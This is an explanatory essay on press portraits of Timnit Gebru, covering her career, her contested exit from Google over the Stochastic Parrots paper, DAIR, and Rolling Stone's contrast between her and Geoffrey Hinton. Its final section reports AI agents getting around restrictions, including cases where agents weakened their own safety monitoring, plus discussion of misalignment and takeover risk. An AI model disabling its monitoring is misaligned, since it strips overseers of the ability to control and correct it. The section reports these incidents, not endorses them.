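# Press profiles of Timnit Gebru as an early warner on AI harms

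## Who is Timnit Gebru, and which portraits present her as an early warner?

Timnit Gebru is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence harms people, and one of the AI industry's best-known critics. She trained as an electrical engineer, worked on audio hardware at Apple, earned a doctorate in computer vision and in 2018 joined Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team. Google forced her out in December 2020 in a dispute centred on a paper about the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while the company says she resigned. A year later she launched the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she still directs.

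Magazines, newspapers and broadcasters have profiled her many times since then. Several of these portraits present her as an early warner, someone who named AI's harms before they were widely recognised. In 2023, Rolling Stone also contrasted her with prominent AI builders who fear that the technology could wipe out humanity.

A few terms recur in this coverage. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Such models now power chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do. Billy Perrigo's 2022 TIME profile, *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems*, gives false arrests, discrimination in health care and pervasive surveillance as examples. Exploited labour is another. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent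 loss of human control. A person can worry about both, but Gebru has spent her career on present harms and is sceptical about existential risk.

### From audio circuits to Street View

Tom Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), a Wired cover story, is the fullest account of her career. Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, left at 15 when war broke out between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and reached Massachusetts as a refugee after some time in Ireland. She entered Stanford in September 2001 and chose electrical engineering. For a course, she built an experimental electronic piano key, which helped her win an internship at Apple working on audio circuitry for Mac computers and other products. She began working there full-time the next year while continuing her studies. One of her tasks was to find out whether delta-sigma modulators, circuits that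 convert analogue signals to digital ones, would work in the iPhone. Her manager, Niel Warren, remembered her as a "fearless" engineer.

By 2011 Gebru was starting a doctorate at Stanford without a settled direction. She found one in computer vision, which involves writing software that interprets images, and in 2013 joined the lab of Fei-Fei Li. Li had created ImageNet, a database of some 15 million labelled images that helped show how much machine vision improved when researchers trained it on very large sets of examples.

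Gebru's thesis project applied the same method to Google Street View. Two of Li's students had already scraped 50 million Street View images, planning to train a neural network to recognise makes and models of car. Gebru and her collaborators paid online contractors, and car experts they found on Craigslist, to identify 70,000 cars in a sample of the images. They trained their algorithms on those labels and used them to identify 22 million cars in 200 US cities across the full collection. Gebru correlated the cars with census and crime data. Pickup trucks and Volkswagens were associated with more white residents, Buicks and Oldsmobiles with more Black residents, and vans with more crime. She presented the work at a finance event at Stanford in January 2017, and one organiser recalled that it drew more interest than any other talk. The investor Steve Jurvetson came away thinking about how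 much data Google had.

Gebru first made her name with a system that inferred people's race and income from photographs of their streets. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis. According to Simonite, the report made Gebru wonder whether the crime data in her own project reflected biased policing. In the last chapter of her thesis, she called algorithmic bias one of the most important problems facing society and conceded that her own work suffered from it.

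The two long profiles explain this turn slightly differently. Perrigo, in TIME, emphasized an incident in which police handcuffed a Black friend of Gebru's who had just been assaulted. Simonite focused more on her adviser, who urged her to connect her politics with her technical work, and on what she saw at AI conferences. The two accounts agree on the ProPublica story and don't conflict elsewhere.

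### Black in AI, Microsoft and Google

At the field's main annual conference in 2016, Gebru counted six Black people, all of whom she already knew, among 8,500 attendees. Her email list for Black researchers grew into Black in AI, a nonprofit that she co-founded and that held its first workshop at the 2017 conference. After the 2016 meeting she posted a warning on Facebook that began "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world" and named groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers as her real worries. Perrigo quoted a similar passage from an article she wrote shortly after the 2015 conference. She never published that article, so her public warnings date from the Facebook post. In both texts she contrasted her concerns with the fear of rogue machines, years before journalists built stories on that contrast.

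In the summer of 2017, Gebru joined Microsoft Research in New York as a postdoctoral researcher. While there, she worked with Joy Buolamwini of MIT on Gender Shades, their 2018 study of errors in commercial software that classifies faces by gender. Her main project, *Datasheets for Datasets*, came out of her years at Apple, where engineers studied a standardised data sheet for every component they considered for a device. People who built AI systems had no similar practice and tended to use whatever data was available, so Gebru and her collaborators proposed that they document what each dataset contains. She later told Julia Angwin, in an interview for The Markup, that the idea was based on her experience as a circuit designer.

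Jeff Dean and Samy Bengio, two senior people at Google, suggested at the first Black in AI workshop that Gebru work at the company. She hesitated. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that several people had sat her down to warn her about Google's record with women. Margaret Mitchell, who had founded the Ethical AI team, persuaded her by offering to share its leadership, and Gebru started in September 2018.

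The team's main job was research, but it also tried to change products, and Simonite reported several results. In January 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced model cards, short documents that record where an algorithm performs well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted them. Gmail's suggested replies stopped using gendered pronouns after a team member talked to a Gmail engineer. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to public figures and offer it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling far broader services. These changes were modest for such a large company, but they mean that Gebru had some practice in getting harms fixed as well as pointing them out.

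She lost the job over the paper now known as Stochastic Parrots, which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender, Mitchell and others about the risks of large language models. She launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, the first anniversary of her exit. In 2026 Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* listed her as DAIR's founder and executive director, co-founder of Black in AI, and treasurer of AddisCoder, a nonprofit that teaches programming to Ethiopian high school students.

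### The portraits

Two pieces presented Gebru as an early warner well before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022, so neither was written with hindsight about chatbots. Fortune's *Timnit Gebru* (2021), an entry in a list of the world's greatest leaders, credits her with having "tirelessly sounded the alarm" about bias in AI. The line under Simonite's headline describes a star engineer "who warned that messy AI can spread racism".

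The 2023 portraits are retrospective. O'Neil's *These Women Tried to Warn Us about AI* (2023), written for Rolling Stone, is about Gebru and other women, and its subheading includes the words "the warning signs have been there all along". Harris's *'There was all sorts of toxic behaviour'* (2023), a feature for The Guardian, linked the loss of her job to her pointing out the inequalities built into AI. TIME's *Timnit Gebru* (2023), an entry in its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, called her a "torchbearer" for responsible AI. The most recent portraits include two interviews on the American news programme Democracy Now!, *Deep Unlearning* (2026) in August and *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) in October.

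| Date | Outlet | Author | Form | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | MIT Technology Review | Karen Hao | Edited interview | Her own account of Google, two weeks after her exit |
| 2021 | Fortune | – | List entry | A researcher whose warnings became inconvenient to her employer |
| June 2021 | Wired | Simonite | Reported profile | Whether a tech company can tolerate criticism from within |
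| January 2022 | TIME | Billy Perrigo | Reported profile | The launch of DAIR, and who holds power over AI |
| 2023 | The Guardian | Harris | Interview-based feature | Her sacking, AI's dangers and bias in big tech |
| August 2023 | Rolling Stone | O'Neil | Group feature | Women who warned about AI before the public listened |
| 2023 | TIME | – | List entry | Her influence on AI ethics since leaving Google |
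| June 2026 | Scientific American | Megha Satyanarayana | Edited interview | Independent research in an age of corporate AI |
| August 2026 | Democracy Now! | – | Broadcast interview | AI hype and racial bias |
| October 2026 | Democracy Now! | – | Broadcast interview | Existential risk as a way for companies to avoid oversight |

### Why the form matters

Some of these pieces are better evidence than others. An edited interview records what Gebru said, usually without a reply from anyone else. The MIT Technology Review interview came from a single video call on 14 December 2020, which the magazine "edited and condensed". Google declined to comment on its contents. Gebru said she had suspicions about which vice presidents had turned against her team, for instance, but readers can't judge whether she was right. The interview is still valuable as a record of how she saw things, since she gave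 it within two weeks of the events and had little time to polish the story. It is weak evidence of what Google's managers were thinking.

The same goes for Scientific American, where she described her field as "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complained that researchers skip basic practices such as documentation and keeping test questions out of the training data. (A model trained on the test questions will score higher than it should.) An AI company might have wanted to reply, but the format has no place for a response. Angwin's interview is a partial exception. Gebru criticised a New York Times article on language models by Steven Johnson, and a note in the text gives Johnson's response that taking such models seriously is "not just 'AI hype.'" Her complaint was that the press, which should be a check on power, was adding to Silicon Valley's.

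Simonite's reported profile tests Gebru's account by drawing on people who knew her at Apple, Stanford and Google, on the company's responses, and on notes she made at the time. Some of what he found complicates the picture of her as a lone early warner. Other researchers had founded an annual workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2014, when, according to its co-founder Moritz Hardt, people thought the subject was silly. Gebru didn't attend in 2016 or 2017, because she was still mainly building AI. She was earlier than the public and most of the industry, but she wasn't first. Simonite also quoted an anonymous Google researcher who considered her behaviour "very far outside the norm", a judgement unlikely to appear in an interview with Gebru alone. She evidently considers the article fair enough to rely on, since her Mastodon profile links to it beside her statement that Google fired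 her.

Even a reported profile has limits. For private meetings Simonite often had only Gebru's recollection, and he marked it as such.

List entries and programme summaries are the weakest evidence, because they compress a dispute into a sentence or two, and a reader's impression depends heavily on the wording. TIME included both versions of her exit in its 2023 entry, while the summary of the August interview on Democracy Now! presents it as fact that Google fired her for writing the paper. In a group feature such as O'Neil's, the writer chooses the people to fit a theme, so readers learn very little from the fact that they all fit it.

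### Her standing in 2026

Since 2023, Gebru's reputation has grown and her criticism of the industry has broadened. She told Scientific American that computer science first attracted her as a puzzle about using cleverer algorithms to do more with less memory and fewer resources. She described the current approach as pretending to have all the data and chips in the world and seeing what happens. She offered Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds language revitalisation tools on its own computing cluster, as a better model. In the October interview with Democracy Now! she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of marketing unreliable systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it.

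The occasion for that interview was the Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel". The Swedish-German philanthropist Jakob von Uexkull created it in 1980 after the Nobel Foundation rejected a proposal for two new prizes, according to Right Livelihood's *Press Kit*. ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported 200 nominations from 72 countries. The foundation announced four recipients on 30 September 2026: Gebru, the Pakistani human rights lawyer Jalila Haider, the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association and the Rural Women's Assembly of Southern Africa. Right Livelihood's *2026 Award Presentation* (2026) gives 1 December as the date of the ceremony in Stockholm.

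Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours Gebru "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice and lived experience, but does not mention foresight. The citation is closer to Perrigo's 2022 portrait, in which she wanted people to ask who builds AI and who benefits from it, than to Rolling Stone's.

Simon & Schuster will publish Gebru's own account, *Deep Unlearning*, in the United States on 16 February 2027. Verso will publish a 320-page edition in Britain on 2 March, subtitled *The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, which it describes as "part autobiography, part manifesto". Scientific American's author page, *Stories by Timnit Gebru*, gives an earlier title, *The View from Somewhere*. That title appears to be a response to "the view from nowhere", the ideal of the scientist without a standpoint,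 which she attacked in a 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review.

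## How do the profiles tell the story of her exit from Google?

The dispute that led to Gebru's exit from Google lasted less than two weeks, from 19 November to 2 December 2020. The profiles agree on most of what happened in that time but differ on what to call her exit and what caused it. Each leaves out something that another presents as important.

### From the order to retract to the end of the job

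The Stochastic Parrots paper, a survey of earlier research, grew out of questions from Google colleagues, who were asking Gebru's team what to consider when building large language models. In September 2020, Gebru asked Emily Bender whether she had written anything on the subject that Gebru could cite. Gebru told the podcast Reimagining the Internet in 2023 that she had been forwarding Bender's tweets, and that Bender sent her an outline the day after she asked. Seven people wrote the paper, five of them at Google.

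Gebru was open about the project within Google. According to Simonite, she mentioned it to the communications department and to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, who replied that he would "definitely learn from reading it". Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reports that she submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later.

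On the afternoon of 19 November, a meeting with Megan Kacholia, a vice president, appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it was due to start. Kacholia ordered her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors, and set a deadline of 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. As Gebru recalled it, Kacholia said that product leaders and others at the company had found the work unacceptable, but she did not clearly explain why.

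On Thanksgiving Day, Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, read her a document listing the paper's flaws. Kacholia had given it to him with instructions to read it to her but not to send it. By Gebru's recollection and her notes, the document suggested no specific edits. It said that the paper handled topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and it claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply that asked how she might revise the paper. She titled it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still didn't know whose feedback it was. Kacholia responded on Monday, 30 November, by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off.

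Gebru sent two emails the next day. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more transparent review process for future research. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she'd had time to make sure her team could cope.

The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that women made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year and 39% of Bengio's, yet he had no incentive to do better than anyone else. She described the order to retract as "silencing marginalized voices" and recommended seeking outside pressure on Google's leaders, for example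 from the Congressional Black Caucus.

On the evening of 2 December, someone Gebru managed messaged her, "You resigned??" Gebru then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google would not agree to Gebru's conditions and that the end of her employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of her email to the list had been "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

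### Fired or resigned?

Both sides rely on the same email from Gebru. Dean told staff that Gebru had said she would leave if Google didn't meet her demands, and that the company accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru says Google fired her. She had asked to settle a last date after her holiday, and the company shut down her account before she got back. When the host of Reimagining the Internet said she had "left the private sector", she corrected him, saying she was "definitely fired".

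None of the main profiles prints the email containing Gebru's conditions, and their paraphrases differ. Simonite writes that she would leave after preparing her team. Perrigo, in TIME, writes that she said she would resign after tying up loose ends. O'Neil, in Rolling Stone, writes that Gebru would "consider resigning", which makes Google's position look weaker than the other two versions do.

It seems clear that Gebru raised the possibility of leaving. But she proposed to leave later, on a date to be agreed, and Google ended her employment immediately, citing her conduct in a different email. A company simply accepting a resignation wouldn't have needed to cite her conduct. MIT Technology Review's phrase, "forced out", is probably the fairest short description.

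In her first tweet about the firing, which O'Neil quotes, Gebru attributed it to "my email to Brain women and Allies" and did not mention the paper. Later summaries often say that Google fired her for writing the paper. The paper started the dispute, but Gebru sent two emails between the order to retract it and her dismissal, and Google cited one of them.

### Dean's objections

Dean set out Google's case against the paper in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He first objected that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had then submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' feedback. In a letter that Vice describes, the staff group behind the 2018 Google walkouts responded with the company's own data, reporting that most internal approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after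 it. If those figures are right, Google rarely enforced the rule that Gebru broke.

Dean's second objection was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work that made them more efficient, and that it raised concerns about bias without covering recent attempts to reduce it. Bender gave a draft to MIT Technology Review, which reported in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) that the draft had 128 references. These covered several efforts to shrink models and to measure their bias, which the authors considered insufficient. This only partly answers Dean's objection, which was that the paper left out newer work and research on reducing bias, not measuring it.

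Even if Dean was right about the missing citations, they don't explain an order to retract the paper. Authors usually fix such gaps by adding the citations, and Bender said she was "very open" to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that Google's reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Simonite reports that the complaint about energy concerned one of the paper's eight sections, and that Dean repeated it so often that researchers joked about carving it on his tombstone. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

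Dean's reasons also differ somewhat from those Bengio had read out a week earlier, at least as Gebru noted them down. Both versions included the charge that the authors had ignored existing safeguards. Dean's email did not include the complaint that the paper was too gloomy about the technology, and gave scholarly quality as the problem.

### What each portrait leaves out

Karen Hao's interview for MIT Technology Review best conveys what the episode was like for Gebru. She cried in the meeting with Kacholia. She had seen reviewers water down her team's findings before, so she expected a fight about wording and kept asking what they wanted her to change. She thought Bengio had been shielding her from other leaders, and she was surprised that Dean had signed off on her removal. She was also less certain about the cause than many who later wrote about her. Asked whether the paper was the real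 issue, she said she didn't know and doubted it was the only issue.

However, the interview omits both emails she sent on 1 December and Google's claim that she resigned. Someone who read only the interview would conclude that Google dismissed her for resisting a retraction, and wouldn't learn that she had set terms for staying. Hao's magazine had reported Dean's version earlier that month, so regular readers may have known it.

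Simonite supplies much of the missing context, some of it unflattering to Gebru. The anonymous researcher who thought her behaviour abnormal described an argument on a mailing list in the summer of 2020. After a male colleague posted enthusiastically about a new text-generation system, Gebru warned that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others continued the thread without acknowledging her, she called them out. The researcher said that episodes like this made some people avoid her or certain technical topics. Gebru agreed that the exchange became heated but thought it had been productive, because it made people pay attention to how Google treated women.

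Her conflicts with management began earlier. Two months after joining, she took part in the walkout over Google's treatment of women. Later she and a colleague warned Dean about past harassment accusations against a male researcher. After the researcher's lawyers accused the two women of defamation, Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own counsel.

Simonite considers several explanations for what happened in November:

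- **Commercial sensitivity.** Language models already helped to power Google's search engine. One employee told him that resistance to research grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads".
- **A turf battle.** Other teams at Google also worked on responsible AI and had closer ties to its products. Two of them attended a meeting of 40 employees about the future of language models in September 2020, to which nobody from Gebru's team received an invitation.
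- **Her record of challenging managers.** Other researchers could usually work through objections to a paper, but Gebru got little chance to. Google said managers had held back details of the feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company.

These could all be true, because Google made two decisions. The first two are reasons to block the paper, and the third better explains why Google then removed Gebru so abruptly. After her exit, another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. That is some further evidence of commercial sensitivity, since it suggests the company was nervous about the subject as well as about Gebru. But Simonite concedes that it is "not clear exactly who decided" to quash Gebru's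 paper, or why, and the later profiles don't settle it. His main omission is the argument about deadlines. He reports Dean's claim that the authors hadn't followed the approval process, but not the two-week rule or the staff's figures.

O'Neil's account is much shorter, and she uses it to show that a woman gave a warning and a powerful company didn't listen. She includes Google's claim that Gebru resigned, along with Dean's concession that the paper "surveyed valid concerns about LLMs". When she asked Google for comment, a representative pointed her to a 2020 article about the company's promise to investigate the exit, and O'Neil notes that Google never released the results. She leaves out the critical colleagues, the rival explanations and the later firing of Gebru's co-lead, Mitchell. Leaving out Mitchell's firing is surprising, because it would have strengthened O'Neil's argument.

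Google failed to silence the warning, which is the bigger problem with this version. The paper came out in 2021, and the dispute made it famous. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that it got so much attention "because Google connected it to firing Dr. Gebru". Gebru said in the Associated Press's *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022) that she didn't think it "would have made waves" otherwise. The authors hadn't expected a scandal, and Mitchell had thought readers would find the paper boring.

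Google kept some names off the paper. The published version lists four authors. Gebru told Reimagining the Internet that Mark Diaz, who had contributed a point about where older people write about age discrimination, was still at Google and that the company told him he couldn't be named.

### The aftermath at Google

By 4 December 2020, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter protesting Gebru's removal. By 15 December the totals had passed 2,600 and 4,300. The signatories called her removal "an act of retaliation". KUNC's *Google employees say scientist's ouster was unprecedented research censorship* (2020) reports that they wanted senior leaders to explain to her team why managers had rejected the paper. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reports that some outside academics refused to review the company's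 AI papers until it changed its position. Their protest was pointed because Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organisation, and conferences depend on volunteer reviewers.

Gebru's former team wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking for her reinstatement, an apology, and Kacholia's removal from their chain of command. Of Kacholia, they wrote, "We have lost trust in her as a leader" (Fortune, 2020).

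Google fired Mitchell next. Sources inside the company told Simonite that Mitchell had written a script to collect notes from her work email account documenting incidents she considered discriminatory. Google began investigating on 19 January 2021, suspended her the next day and fired her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios, reported in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said it had found "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. A Reuters report carried by NDTV adds that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action.

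Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The two accounts could both be true, since she may well have broken a security rule while gathering evidence of discrimination. Google did not publish its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have treated another employee as harshly for the same thing.

Others left by choice, including Bengio, who went to Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google. The fairness conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, an academic who studies AI's social effects, turned down a $60,000 Google grant.

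Google's reforms were mixed. Dean apologised for not having "handled this situation with more sensitivity", and said executives' performance reviews would consider progress on diversity. This partly met the demand for accountability in Gebru's email to the list. Slashdot's *Google Pledges Changes To Research Oversight After Internal Revolt*, quoting Reuters, describes a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and help scientists through the review process. Most papers would need no extra vetting, but a source at Google told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Gebru had asked to know who was judging her research and how. The new process may have been more predictable, but it also gave more say to the parts of the company with the most to lose from critical findings.

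### Her case for independent research

Gebru had drawn her main conclusion by December 2020, when she told Hao that there "needs to be a lot more independent research" and that researchers should have more options than corporations and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder. She did not say that companies should stop doing AI ethics research altogether. She thought it might still be worthwhile with labour and whistleblower protections and outside oversight. Without them, she thought, ethicists inside companies risked serving as a "fig leaf", a phrase she borrowed from Mitchell. She did not see universities as a refuge either, because she thought they shared the same racism and sexism and took money from the same firms. Discussing her book *Empire of AI* (2025) in Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, Hao similarly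 compared the industry's funding of AI researchers to fossil fuel companies bankrolling most climate scientists.

Gebru founded DAIR to create another option. She was already raising money for it when Simonite interviewed her in 2021, and by its launch that December it had $3.7 million from philanthropies including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. She told TIME that "we need alternatives" because people who are always trying to convince others of AI's harms have no time to build their own version of the future.

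Two months later she told Associated Press that she had spent much of her time at Google trying to change how other people behaved, for instance by emailing the organisers of a workshop with 15 male speakers, and that she no longer wanted to work that way. She wanted DAIR's researchers to study communities they belonged to. One of its first projects used satellite images to trace the legacy of apartheid in South African townships, and the research fellow working on it, Raesetje Sefala, had grown up in one. By 2023 DAIR had also recruited labour organisers and refugee advocates, people Gebru told O'Neil she would "never be able to hire in academia or industry".

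The profiles acknowledge some drawbacks of independence. Perrigo noted that DAIR could afford only a handful of studies, and Simonite noted that few institutions outside the industry have the data and computing power to match what companies do. An outside institute also can't get a product changed by talking to an engineer, as Gebru's team did with Gmail. Foundations have their own priorities, but they don't sell language models, so they have less reason to suppress criticism of them.

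If anything, Gebru's position has become firmer. In June 2026, Scientific American asked her what needed to change in American science. She said its incentives must be "decoupled from corporations or the military" and that "the funding needs to come from a different place". This time she didn't mention protections for researchers who stay inside companies, though her answer was brief and she said she would "start and stop" with funding.

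## How did Rolling Stone set her against Geoffrey Hinton, and does the contrast hold?

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, and journalists often call him its "godfather". In spring 2023, aged 75, he left Google after a decade there so he could speak freely about the danger of machines outsmarting people and taking control. The New York Times put him on its front page on 2 May. Later that month he joined Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and several hundred others in signing a one-sentence letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

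In her Rolling Stone feature that August, O'Neil asked how that risk would have changed if people had listened to Gebru. Her contrast between Gebru and Hinton is persuasive about whose warnings get attention, but it is a weaker argument about which dangers are real, and events since 2023 have weakened that argument further.

### Who says what in the feature

O'Neil wrote about five women, starting with Gebru and then her Gender Shades co-author, Joy Buolamwini. Safiya Noble wrote *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) after a search for "Black girls" returned racist pornography. Rumman Chowdhury led an ethics team at Twitter that found the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white women's faces over those of people of colour. Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a professor at the London School of Economics, worries that automated systems lock poor people out of services. Her team interviewed a woman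 in Los Angeles who could not get housing because of a "vulnerability index" score and made progress only after cornering a city official at a public event.

Hinton appears twice in the article. Near the start, O'Neil writes that the front-page story about him accelerated an existing trend of powerful men in the industry speaking out against their own technology, whom she calls the "AI Doomers". Later, after recounting Gebru's exit from Google, O'Neil writes that Hinton was "nowhere to be seen" at the time. O'Neil attributes this remark only to "she", probably meaning Gebru, although the previous paragraph is also about Noble.

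The feature quotes Gebru on how few Black people she saw at AI conferences, how long she has been "yelling about this", and the people she could hire at DAIR, but not on extinction. Chowdhury criticizes the "Doomers" most sharply. She says they worry about AI setting off a nuclear weapon because they seldom suffer structural inequality, being "wealthy enough to get out of it", or white or male enough. In her telling, they claim that they will build something capable of killing everyone and that only they have the skill to deal with it, which she calls "insane". Buolamwini says people's lives are at stake because of overreliance on technical systems, not because of a superintelligent one. O'Neil makes the rest of the argument herself.

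Chowdhury may be right about why some people overlook discrimination. But we can't judge whether a fear is justified by the wealth or race of the person who holds it, and the feature gives no figures on who does.

### What Hinton said

The feature's central remark comes from an interview that CNN (2023) broadcast on the day of the front-page story. The host, Jake Tapper, mentioned that Google had forced Gebru out and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind "the whistleblowers" more. (Tapper used the pronoun "his" for Gebru, and Hinton corrected him.) Hinton replied that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He also said that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over.

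O'Neil writes that Hinton said this of "Gebru's ideas", which narrows his remark slightly, since he was responding to a question from Tapper about several people, which he never answered. She also leaves out his comment about leaving first, which helps him because Gebru had raised her concerns from inside the company and lost her job.

O'Neil asked Hinton about both matters. He said that he'd had no interactions with Gebru at Google, and that he decided not to comment publicly on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views. This is plausible, since Simonite also found researchers at Google who disagreed about her. But it's a weak excuse for complete silence, because Hinton could have stayed neutral on her conduct and still asked the company to explain how it had reviewed her paper.

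Hinton stood by his view that machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" would be a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he added that those are "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". O'Neil summarises this as Hinton being more concerned about his hypothetical than about the present reality. The summary ranks his concerns accurately but leaves out his statement that the present harms are urgent.

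Two women who, like Gebru, had left Google against their will drew the contrast within days of Hinton's announcement, before O'Neil did. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out during his years of influence at the company, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

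Meredith Whittaker, who organised Google employees against a Pentagon drone contract and now runs the Signal Foundation, was harsher about Hinton. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said he was on an "autumn-years redemption tour" and hadn't shown up when younger colleagues took risks. She said she never saw him at the rallies, or saw him support anyone when Google hired a union-busting firm. She argued that staying silent while a company retaliates amounts to endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

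This criticism is fair as far as Hinton's conduct goes. He had more standing than almost anyone at Google and little to lose, yet he failed to defend colleagues with different fears about AI. But he probably wasn't hiding a fear of extinction while others spoke up, because he said in May 2023 that he had only recently changed his mind about how well AI systems could reason.

### What Gebru says about extinction

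Gebru has made the argument against existential risk herself, elsewhere and over many years. In November 2026 she told Duran (2026), in the podcast *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she had asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the existential risk. By her account, he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. After the 2016 conference, she wrote on Facebook that she was not worried about machines taking over, and warned that AI would "benefit a few while harming a great many" if its makers actively excluded many people from creating it.

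By 2023 she had a different objection, about responsibility. She told John Harris of The Guardian that talk of language models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool" (reported in Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*). She argued that builders can then blame a super-powerful system that nobody understands, even though they chose its characteristics for profit. She called such talk "extremely distracting" from real harms.

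Her recent statements are mostly about money and power. She told Duran that the coded message from tech billionaires is that AI will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. In October 2026 she gave an interview to Democracy Now!, two days after executives including Musk and Amodei joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). In the programme's paraphrase, she finds claims of existential risk overblown. She argued that companies were seeking regulatory capture to avoid liability under existing laws.

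Together, the feature and these statements form an argument with three premises: the harms Gebru describes are happening now while those Hinton warns of are hypothetical, fear of extinction distracts from present harms, and the people who spread that fear profit from it.

### Are Hinton's dangers still hypothetical?

The contrast largely held in August 2023. Detroit alone faced three lawsuits over wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, while nobody had built a machine generally smarter than people.

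The difference is smaller now. When Tapper asked how AI could kill humans, Hinton said that a system able to program would "figure out ways of getting around restrictions we put on it". AI agents have since gotten around some restrictions. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

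None of this is close to extinction, and people who doubted the danger before the incidents can still doubt it. One of them is Jerry Kaplan, an AI veteran whom Lehmann (2026) interviewed about the incidents in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Hinton's scenario also requires systems that are much smarter than people and that people can't shut down. Whittaker answered in 2023 that we could still unplug the servers.

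The evaluation group METR gave some support to both sides in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, as the company claimed. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and training, which isn't very reassuring if capabilities keep growing. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, largely because AI is doing more of the work. She also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. That is one person's forecast, and METR's review doesn't go nearly as far.

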